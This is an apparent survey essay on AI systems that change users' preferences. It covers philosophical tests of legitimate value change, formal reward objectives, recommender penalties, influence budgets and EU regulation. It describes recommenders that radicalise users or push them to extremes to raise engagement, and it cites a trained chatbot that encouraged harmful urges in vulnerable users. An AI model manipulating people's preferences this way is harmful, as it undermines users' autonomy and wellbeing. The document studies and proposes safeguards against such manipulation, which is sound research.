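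The student's refusal may carry little weight, however. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way and change what they care about. Having a child is a standard example. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts it with deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain is and how much one values staying dry. A prospective parent may expect having a child to change her values, so she has to decide which values to base the choice on. The student has a similar problem, because all she knows of classical music is that it bores her.

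This objection is a reason to give the earlier self's refusal less weight, but it doesn't justify overriding that refusal, since a cult could also tell a reluctant recruit that he won't understand until he joins.

The same difficulty affects the usual defence of nudges. Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". If a child comes to like apples because the canteen put them at eye level, it is unclear under this standard whether the child should judge by the old tastes or the new ones. Sunstein and Paul wrote a 2019 paper on how transformative experiences affect this standard.

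### Approval by the later self

The later self knows what the change was like, and people often refine their judgements with experience. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective "final reward". It scores every step by the preference state that the person has at the end:

R_{θ_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{θ_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_{θ_H}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

In Bob's case, real-time reward favours exposing him to conspiracy theories only if the system counts three or more steps. Final reward favours it even if the system counts just one. Exposure scores 100 because Bob has become a believer by the time he judges it, while leaving him alone scores 10.

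The student, the feed reader and the lawyer are all glad that they changed, so all three changes pass this test. The main objection is that the influence may have produced their approval. In the experiment that Ashton and Franklin cite, people often adopted views that the researchers had falsely recorded as theirs. The feed reader may likewise approve of his new values only because the feed changed him.

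People can also come to approve of their situation without anyone trying to persuade them. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Preferences that adjust to fit what is available are called adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used this idea to argue against measuring people's welfare by their satisfaction. A woman who never had the chance to go to school may say that she doesn't want an education, but this does not show that her society treats her well. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship which argues that unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care, risk and obedience.

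Adaptive preferences are also a problem for tests based on the earlier self's approval. Suppose the student's family had taught her that concerts were not for people like them. Her dislike of classical music at fifteen would then be an adaptive preference, and using it to judge the change would protect her family's influence from her teacher's.

Some adaptation is sensible, though. A runner who loses the use of her legs may come to care about swimming instead. Elster distinguishes people who deliberately fit their desires to their circumstances from people whose desires adjust without their noticing. Nussbaum instead lists capabilities, such as being healthy and being able to use one's mind, that she thinks people should have whether or not they have learned to want them. Her approach would support the teacher. But someone has to write the list, and using it means judging changes by where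 they lead rather than by how they happen.

### Weighing the two selves

If neither a person's earlier self nor her later self should have the final say, perhaps both should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values she holds at different times.

Here is a simple version for Bob. Let w be the weight of natural Bob's scores and 1 − w the weight of the believer's. For a single step, the totals are

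expose Bob: −100w + 100(1 − w)

leave Bob alone: 10w − 100(1 − w)

With equal weights, these come to 0 and −45, so the system exposes him. It leaves him alone only if natural Bob's weight is above about 0.65.

Diana's payoffs are the same, so her threshold is also 0.65. To leave Bob alone and still nudge Diana, the designers would have to weight natural Bob above 0.65 and tired Diana below it. They can encode this judgement in the formula but can't use the formula to justify it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that dividing a person into selves at different times ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

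### Approval under reflection

We could also ask what the person would want if she could think about it under ideal conditions. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a judge who is "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

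This test works best for the feed reader. If he despises the other party's supporters because he believes they all behave like the people in his feed, accurate information about them should soften his view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could estimate what a person would come to want after further thought by combining a model of how she reasons with a framework for reasoning about values.

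Asking what a fully informed person would approve of is less useful for the student, because it is unclear whether being fully informed includes knowing what it is like to love music. If it does, the informed student already has the taste she is supposed to judge, so her approval is no more independent than her later self's. If it doesn't, she lacks information Paul considers essential. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that when values change by drift, choice or transformation rather than by learning, the new values need not be better informed than the old ones. The lawyer might know all the relevant facts both before and after therapy but care about different things.

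Nobody can put a person into these ideal conditions. Carroll and colleagues consider correcting her ordinary answers for every bias instead, but this would require a complete account of how human judgement goes wrong. In practice, an AI system would have to guess what she would think. She would have trouble challenging the guess, because the system could treat her disagreement as a sign that she hadn't reflected enough. Her conclusions might also depend on the order in which she considered the arguments, in which case a system that chose the order would partly determine what she concluded.

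### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. A person may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system needs to know a user's meta-preferences to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Methods that only identify a change's cause cannot make this distinction, because a user may welcome a change that the recommender caused.

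Some of these preferences are about the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a system that kept this taste fixed would frustrate that wish. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences". Someone might be glad to lose a prejudice by getting to know the people concerned but object to losing it through hypnosis.

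Meta-preferences could supply the information that distinguishes Diana from Bob. On the couch, Diana may not want a nudge but may still wish she were the kind of person who exercises. Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that a reward function can also score changes from one preference state to another. Tired Diana could then give a high score to

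θ_tired → θ_energised

and natural Bob could give a low score to

θ_natural → θ_influenced

even though their other payoffs are the same.

The lawyer's case also looks different if he has long wished that he cared less about his career, because the therapist then helped him with something he already wanted, though it wasn't what he asked for. The test is less useful for the student, who may never have wondered whether she wanted to enjoy Schubert. The feed fails the test if its reader regrets his anger, but passes if he is proud of it and so has what Ashton and Franklin call a "righteous-hatred".

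Ashton and Franklin give authority to meta-preferences, partly because these are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. On one reading, this happened to Alice when she ordered the burger. More serious experiences, such as a chronic illness, can change meta-preferences as well.

A recommender could also change meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin concede. For example, a feed might first persuade a reader that anger is a civic duty and then make him angry, and he would approve. We don't know how easily this could happen. Appealing to preferences about meta-preferences does not solve the problem, because those can also change.

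Meta-preferences may also be bad guides before any AI system has influenced them. A gay teenager whose community has taught him to be ashamed of his desires may sincerely wish to lose them. A system that acted on this wish would add to the harm his community has done.

### Whether the person could direct the change

Nora Ammann, who researches value change and AI, proposes judging a change of values by how it came about. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person whose values are changing determines its course and can slow, stop or redirect it. The word "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where it concerns a government's procedures rather than the quality of its decisions.

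Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and he can stop at any time. The other joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same new value, so the value itself cannot explain why the second case is troubling.

A third person acquires a taste for jazz from recommended videos, a case Ammann considers ambiguous. The viewer could have stopped watching, but never set out to like jazz, and the platform chose the videos for its own commercial reasons. The man with the political feed is in a similar position. He can close the app at any time, but he cannot see which posts it left out, and the angrier he becomes, the less he wants to stop. Telling him how the feed works might not be enough, since Ashton and Franklin hold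 that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works.

The lawyer's case passes Ammann's test more easily. He can argue with his therapist, reject her suggestions or find another one, as long as she doesn't hide what she is doing. The student's case is harder to judge because she had to attend the lessons and her teacher meant to change her from the start. Ammann plans to compare her own account with cases from parenting and education. A defender of the account could say that the school made the student attend but left her free to keep disliking music, which may be part of the difference between teaching and indoctrination.

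Ammann's test assumes that people can direct themselves towards values they don't yet hold. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explains why this seems impossible. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what her old values imply. If they don't, she has changed, but she didn't bring about the change herself.

Agnes Callard answers that the dependence can run the other way. In what she calls aspiration, a person can act for the sake of a value that she is still trying to acquire and only partly understands. The first jazz listener does this when he keeps going to concerts. This also makes Paul's problem less severe, because a person can approach a new value gradually instead of having to refuse it or adopt it all at once. The student did not aspire to love music at first, but she might have started to once she had joined the choir, and from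 then on her teacher would have been helping her with a project of her own. Still, a partial grasp of a value can mislead people, since conspiracy theories also give them the sense of a truth just out of reach.

Another objection to Ammann's test is that people sometimes choose to give up the ability to change course. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and Alice did something milder when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests. If legitimacy requires that a person can always reverse course, their precautions count against the legitimacy of what they did.

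Ammann's criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, which she accepts because she fears much worse outcomes without such a criterion. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the people affected could somehow direct or reverse the process. The criterion also limits attempts to keep people as they are. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, and a system that locks in people's current values prevents legitimate changes.

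To apply any such test, developers need to know why someone changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while giving feedback to an AI system. Their answers may look much the same whether they have been working out what they think or are answering partly at random. In the first case, developers should give more weight to later answers, and in the second they should use methods that tolerate noise.

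Sharma and colleagues had to turn the idea of legitimate change into instructions for the language models that rated conversations with Claude. They defined a distorted value judgement as a change in the user's sense of right and wrong that does not reflect the user's "authentic values". This includes cases where the user adopts the assistant's confident moral verdicts "without critical engagement". Someone reading a conversation may be able to tell whether the user questioned a verdict, but will find it much harder to tell which of her values are authentic, and the people and theories discussed here disagree about what makes a value authentic.

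### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment altogether. Carroll, Franklin and Ashton co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who developed the formal model and the work on meta-preferences.

They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. The lawyer may prefer to work late because he is loyal to his colleagues, because he is afraid of failing or because he loves the law. These reasons matter for whether he should change, but a single score for working late leaves them out. He may also have no settled way of weighing his career against his children, so a system would have no complete ranking to discover. He can use expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, to pursue his preferences consistently, but not to decide which preferences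 are acceptable. If his preferences change, the instruction "do what he prefers" no longer specifies what a system should do.

These objections matter less for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function may be good enough. For general-purpose assistants, they propose norms suited to the assistant's social role. Such an assistant would not assume it knows a person's values. It would help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and it would consider other people's interests as well as hers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also looks beyond preferences alone and proposes aligning both AI and institutions with "thick models of value".

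Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something like this. When annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they apply a standard rather than report what they personally want, so their ratings are evidence about how to meet that standard.

Roles help explain our reactions to the three cases. A music teacher's job includes interesting students in music they don't yet enjoy, and a therapist's job includes questioning what patients want. These roles also have limits. A teacher who used music lessons to recruit students for a political party would be abusing her position, even if they were grateful later. Bob's and Diana's cases also differ in the roles involved. A personal trainer is there to encourage people to exercise, but few people open a feed hoping it will convert them.

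The role of a feed is less settled. Its operator may have a duty, like a newspaper editor's, to consider what readers need to know, or may be free, like a shopkeeper, to promote whatever sells. The feed reader who was shown only his opponents' worst behaviour would have a complaint if the operator has an editor's duty, but perhaps not otherwise.

Appealing to roles also does not remove the need for a test of legitimacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that lets a person's values change through "normatively acceptable" forms of exploration, reflection, choice and even drift, and does not manipulate her. To follow this norm, the assistant has to know which forms are acceptable, and here the paper refers to Ammann's work. The paper adds that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards for each role, instead of leaving developers to choose whose preferences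 count.

However, agreement does not guarantee good standards. *Position* (2026), which opposes aligning AI with people's aggregate preferences, notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. Two centuries ago, many people, including some of the girls being taught, would have agreed that a good teacher trains girls to be obedient.

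## Other ways to limit an AI's influence on preferences

People disagree about which value changes are legitimate, and nobody knows how to build a test for this into a machine. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit a system's influence without first settling the question. Most of their methods compare what happens to a person under the system with what would have happened otherwise, so the results depend heavily on how the designers define that alternative.

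### What would have happened otherwise

In their formal model, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has an inaction policy, π_noop, under which it always does nothing. Natural evolution is the course that the person's preferences would then take. A policy π influences her if

P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

Each side gives the probability of every sequence of preference states she might pass through. A system that pushes half its users one way and half the other therefore counts as influencing them, even if their preferences stay the same on average.

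An assistant can do nothing by staying silent, but a feed has to show something, so it is less clear what doing nothing means for a feed. Designers could use a chronological or random feed as the baseline, and the choice would change their estimate of how much influence the system has.

A random feed can itself change a user's views. The strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation clicks more on left-wing posts after seeing right-wing ones. In 30 random posts, she would see about ten from right-wing sources, and in the earlier worked example seven were enough to harden her views as far as the simulation allows. A designer who used the random feed as the baseline would count this hardening as natural.

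### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that designers should predict how a recommender will change its users before deploying it. Their method starts from platforms' existing records of the lists of items each user saw and the item she chose from each list.

The researchers train a neural network to read this history and estimate her next preferences. They can't tell the network what her preferences really are, so they check its estimates against her choices:

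P(next choice) = Σ_u P(next choice | u, next list) × P(u | history)

The sum runs over every set of preferences u she might have. The designers supply the first factor, a rule for how people with given preferences choose from a list, and the network supplies the second. If she keeps picking cookery videos from mixed lists, only preferences that favour cookery predict her choices well, so the network learns to give those preferences a high probability.

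The same network can then simulate her under an untried recommender. The new recommender picks a list, and the researchers use the network's estimate of her preferences to simulate her choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat. Many such runs give a range of possible futures. These futures may be wrong if the new recommender leads to histories unlike any in the records, so the method works best for a platform that has already used many different recommenders.

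The researchers judge the predicted changes by penalising departures from "safe shifts", the kinds of change they trust. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences, and the other is whatever change a random recommender would produce. Ideally, they would have used the preferences of someone who could see and absorb all the content, but no such person exists. Random recommendations at least remove the recommender's own choices.

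The penalty depends on how much better the items she chooses suit her present preferences than her safe ones:

penalty = Σ_t (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

where x_t is the item she chooses at step t. If the videos she now watches are worth 0.8 each by her present preferences and 0.3 by her initial ones, each adds 0.5. A change in how she regards something that the recommender never shows her adds nothing.

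Subtracting these penalties from engagement amounts to adding three scores for the same items, based on her present preferences (real-time reward), her initial preferences (initial reward) and the preferences she would have had under a random feed (natural evolution). The three scores had equal weight in the experiments.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. The users' preferences are points on a circle, and all of them start near 130 degrees. They tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to serve well. Around two other points on the circle, they choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers set this up on purpose so that changing people would pay. These are the average total scores of four recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users:

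| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one small region of the circle. What they consumed there had slightly negative value by their initial standards. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to where they had started.

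The penalty also cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 per cent, to below that of the plain one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised system was trained to increase this sum, so the rise shows only that the training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the sum is a good measure of their welfare.

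Real developers would have to train and test the recommender on the network's simulated users instead. When the researchers did this, the network still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the gap between them. Its estimate of the penalised recommender's total was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For the unpenalised recommender, which changed people most, it estimated 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

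On a real platform, developers could check the network's predicted choices but not its predicted preferences. The researchers also define "preferences" as only whatever explains the next choice, and they accept that this leaves out long-term preferences. The method could therefore approve a recommender that slowly changed what people consider important, as long as their choices stayed much the same. It would also penalise many good changes, such as teaching a bored fifteen-year-old to love classical music, because her preferences would move far from both safe shifts.

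### Removing the reward for changing preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the system's incentive to change people, rather than penalise the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. A user's preferences are delicate. So is the market price of an asset, since the law may forbid a trading system to manipulate the price even though it allows the system to respond to it.

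One approach scores each action by the reward it would bring if a delicate part of the world, such as a user's preferences, developed as it would have under some default action. For a recommender, the designers calculate clicks from the preferences the user would have had under that default action. The system can then increase its reward by choosing posts that suit those preferences, but not by changing her preferences to make her easier to please.

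Designers can get the default preferences by simulating how the user would develop under a policy they trust, writing down a rule for how preferences usually change, or holding her preferences at a fixed value, as a fixed model of her initial values does. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled option, and recommend a fixed value only if the designers expect her preferences to change little.

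For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects the 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long path. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short one. A recommender built this way could respond to new tastes that a user had picked up elsewhere, without an incentive to create them.

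The score is hard to measure because it depends on how a user would have responded to a series of posts if those posts had affected everything except her preferences. No experiment can create this situation over several steps, so designers need a simulation or strong assumptions. If they get the default preferences wrong, the recommendations may be poor, but the incentive to change her preferences still disappears as long as the default doesn't depend on what the system does.

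Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues show this in the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, where readers grow fonder of whatever topics they see. They treat readers' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the site as something the system may try to increase. All three versions of the method slowed the change in interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But interests still changed somewhat, even under a random recommender, which had no aims. They changed faster under an accurate one because it showed people the same topics more often.

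The method therefore relies on stability, the assumption that accidental changes do little harm. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail. If the posts a man finds most interesting, given his current worldview, would also radicalise him, a system designed only to interest him will do so.

They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative within seven weeks, though nothing in the results suggests that the algorithm had learned to cause this change.

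Designers also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate. If they treat loyalty to a site as harmless because readers return for good articles, they leave the system free to make readers return compulsively.

### Six more objectives

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. Real-time reward tends to favour changing people, and initial reward tends to lock them in. The other six are:

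| Objective | What the system maximises | What designers must know or choose | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The score of every step by her preferences at the end | How she will end up | Rewards producing a person who approves |
| Natural-shifts reward | The score of each step by the preferences she would have had without the system | Her natural evolution | Can still push her, and gives no credit for improving on her natural course |
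| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her natural evolution unchanged | Her natural evolution | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step alone | Nothing about her future | Allows one-step influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The score of every step by one chosen set of preferences | Which preferences are the right ones | Moves the moral question into that choice, and can still push her away from them |
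| ParetoUD | A result at least as good as inaction by every preference state she could reach | All the states she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in. Suppose Bob believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, but would recover by the next step if left alone. A system optimizing initial reward would keep him a believer forever. Natural-shifts reward scores only the first step by the believer's preferences, and the rest by the preferences Bob would have had if left alone. A system optimizing it still exposes him to conspiracy theories once, but then lets him recover.

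This depends on calculating the baseline once. If the system recalculates it at every step from Bob's current state, he is a believer and the system exposes him each time. A company that regularly restarted or retrained the system could have the same problem.

The objective also fails to protect Derek, the man who wants to be a poet and would hate being one. Without the assistant, he would keep his ambition and do nothing about it, so the ambition is part of his natural evolution and the assistant scores well by pushing him into poetry. Constrained real-time reward rules this out because becoming a poet changes his preferences, but for the same reason it also rules out nudging Diana off the couch.

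### ParetoUD

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that a policy must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π by the standards of preference state θ. A state is reachable if some policy could lead the person into it. The system then picks a Pareto efficient policy, meaning that any other permitted policy that scores higher by one state's standards scores lower by another's.

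Unlike an objective that adds up scores, this test doesn't have to compare points between selves. It also prevents a strange failure of real-time reward. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a person can be in either of two states:

| Preference state | Score if left alone | Score if influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In both states, she would rather the system left her alone. But every score is 20 points higher in the influenced state, so a system using real-time reward earns more by keeping her there. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. ParetoUD forbids this influence because her preferences in both states are against it.

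The trouble is that one objection is enough. Suppose the system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories with probability p at some step. By natural Bob's standards, that step is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

which is below 10 for any p above zero. Even a one per cent chance of exposure fails the test. The believer would gain 200p, but his gain can't make up for natural Bob's loss. Inaction is the only policy left. For Bob this seems right, but Diana's payoffs are the same, so her trainer may not nudge her even once.

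Systems that can change people more may face more objections. If an assistant is persuasive enough to convince Alice that vegetables are bad for her, that state is reachable under the definition, and the preferences she would have in it help determine whether the assistant may recommend vegetables now. The assistant could therefore be unable to help her even if it would never persuade her of this.

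The test does permit some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system push Taylor into either career. It doesn't rank the two, so an arbitrary tie-break would decide which one Taylor comes to prefer.

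ParetoUD always permits inaction, so it is safe only if doing nothing is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no other policy passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice about a feed that might radicalise people, but it would also count against most therapists and teachers.

### Influence budgets

Kanwal and Tran would allow a system some influence but limit the amount. They compare the person's average preferences under the system with her average preferences under a baseline policy:

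Δ_t = d(average θ_t with the system, average θ_t with the baseline)

where d is some measure of the distance between two preference states. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_T ≤ B

and

Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every step t

B is the total budget and δ_max is the limit for a single step. The baseline can vary with the setting. For a teaching assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one who has a human tutor, so that ordinary learning would not count as suspicious. Their workshop paper sketches a framework and contains no experiments.

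As written, the formulas miss some influence, because Δ_t compares averages and opposite changes cancel out. The recommender that showed topic A with a probability equal to the toy user's present interest in it drove individual users to extremes but left the average unchanged, so it would use none of its budget. Comparing whole distributions of preferences, as the definition of influence does, would fix this.

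Kanwal and Tran intend the single-step limit to control how fast her preferences change, but it limits how far they can be from the baseline. With δ_max at 0.3, a system could keep her preferences 0.3 above the baseline and then move them to 0.3 below it in one step. To control speed, the limit would have to apply to the change in her preferences from one step to the next.

A change also uses more of the total budget the longer it lasts. Suppose the budget is 2 and the system shows the toy user topic A every time. Without a feed, her interest in A would have stayed at 0.55. After 14 recommendations, it is 0.23 higher, and the sum of the gaps has reached 1.92. Even if she then stopped changing, the next step would bring the total to 2.15, which is over the budget. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget rules out almost any lasting change, including one she is glad of.

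The hardest problem is choosing d. If θ is a list of numbers, designers can use ordinary geometric distance. If it is a set of probabilities for what she would choose, they can use a statistical measure of how far two distributions differ. Kanwal and Tran mention both but don't choose between them. Neither kind of measure reflects which changes matter. A new taste for jazz might change thousands of a person's clicks a year, and so count as a larger change in behaviour than a new willingness to deceive her husband, which might change only a handful of her choices. Designers could give honesty more weight than music, but that would require the kind of moral judgement that a neutral limit was supposed to avoid.

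A budget also limits how far a system can change what would have happened anyway, even when that would be harmful. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's present course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If a man's drinking is getting worse, a system that helps him stop moves him a long way from his natural course, so that help would use up much of the budget.

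They therefore combine the budget with other constraints. One is that a system should not, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. This would let Alice's assistant pass on good news from her doctor but not invent any. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so this constraint would remove an effective means of influence. It would not settle moral disagreements, and Kanwal and Tran don't intend it to.

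### User controls and surveys

Some limits don't require a model of the user's preferences. A platform can let her hide a topic, clear her history or switch to a chronological feed. These controls restrict how the platform can influence her and let her decide whether a change is welcome. They work only if she notices the influence and still wants to prevent it.

People can also resist a feed without any special controls. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their preferences don't change too much. Earlier models of this kind assumed that recommendations always affected people. In the toy example, suppose the user ignores every second recommendation of topic A, and that ignoring one doesn't change her interests. Her interest in A still grows, but more slowly, reaching 0.73 instead of 0.84 after 20 recommendations.

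*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a brief change in a feed can have lasting effects. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows her that topic, so she has few chances to correct the estimate. When an outside intervention makes the topic more common for a while, her responses give the system more evidence about her interest. If the system learns from them, it keeps showing her the topic after the intervention ends.

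A user control could work in the same way, correcting the recommender's mistake about a user's tastes instead of changing them. This possibility makes influence harder to measure. If a user still watches more of a topic after an experiment has ended, her tastes may have changed, or the recommender may have learned what they already were.

Platforms can use surveys to optimise for something other than engagement. A platform can ask some users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and use the predictions in its ranking. This rewards posts that people say they value, and can correct for posts that they click on and regret. A feed that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' own ratings contained less anger than the engagement-based feed, but was more one-sided.

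Surveys don't need a baseline, but this also makes them less effective at limiting an AI's influence. They record what people think when they answer, so a ranking based on the answers of Bob the believer would keep showing him conspiracy videos.

### The EU's rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. One prohibition covers subliminal techniques and techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

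This rule applies only when a system both uses a prohibited technique, such as deception, and causes significant harm. It does not cover a feed that does serious harm without such a technique. Its reference to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken is a baseline like those in the technical proposals, but it applies to decisions, which are easier to identify than preferences. A feed may slowly teach a man to despise half the country without ever causing a decision that anyone could identify.

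It is also unclear how "purposefully" applies to a technique that a system learned without anyone intending it. Under the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, a company need not have meant to cause significant harm, and common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This prohibition does not require deception, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful urges in users who were gullible or overdependent on it, and neither trait is on the list. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide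 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with recommenders more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. If they offer several ways of ranking content, they must let users choose between them easily. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option that is not based on profiling, such as a chronological feed. These rules restrict the means platforms use, so a platform can comply with them whatever effect its feed has on people.

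Companies can also make such a choice hard to keep. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram stay on a feed without profiling, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. Even a lasting choice may not undo some of the effects a feed has already had, as the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests.

Articles 34 and 35 address outcomes. They require the largest platforms to assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to civic debate, elections and people's mental well-being, among other things, and to take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through an addictive design, which included endless scrolling and a highly personalised recommender. The finding concerned compulsive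 use rather than changes in what people value.

An outcome rule does not need a complete theory of preferences, but someone has to show that the platform caused the outcome. Article 40 helps by letting approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study these risks. Platform records could show what a recommender selected and how people responded, but not whether the people themselves had changed.
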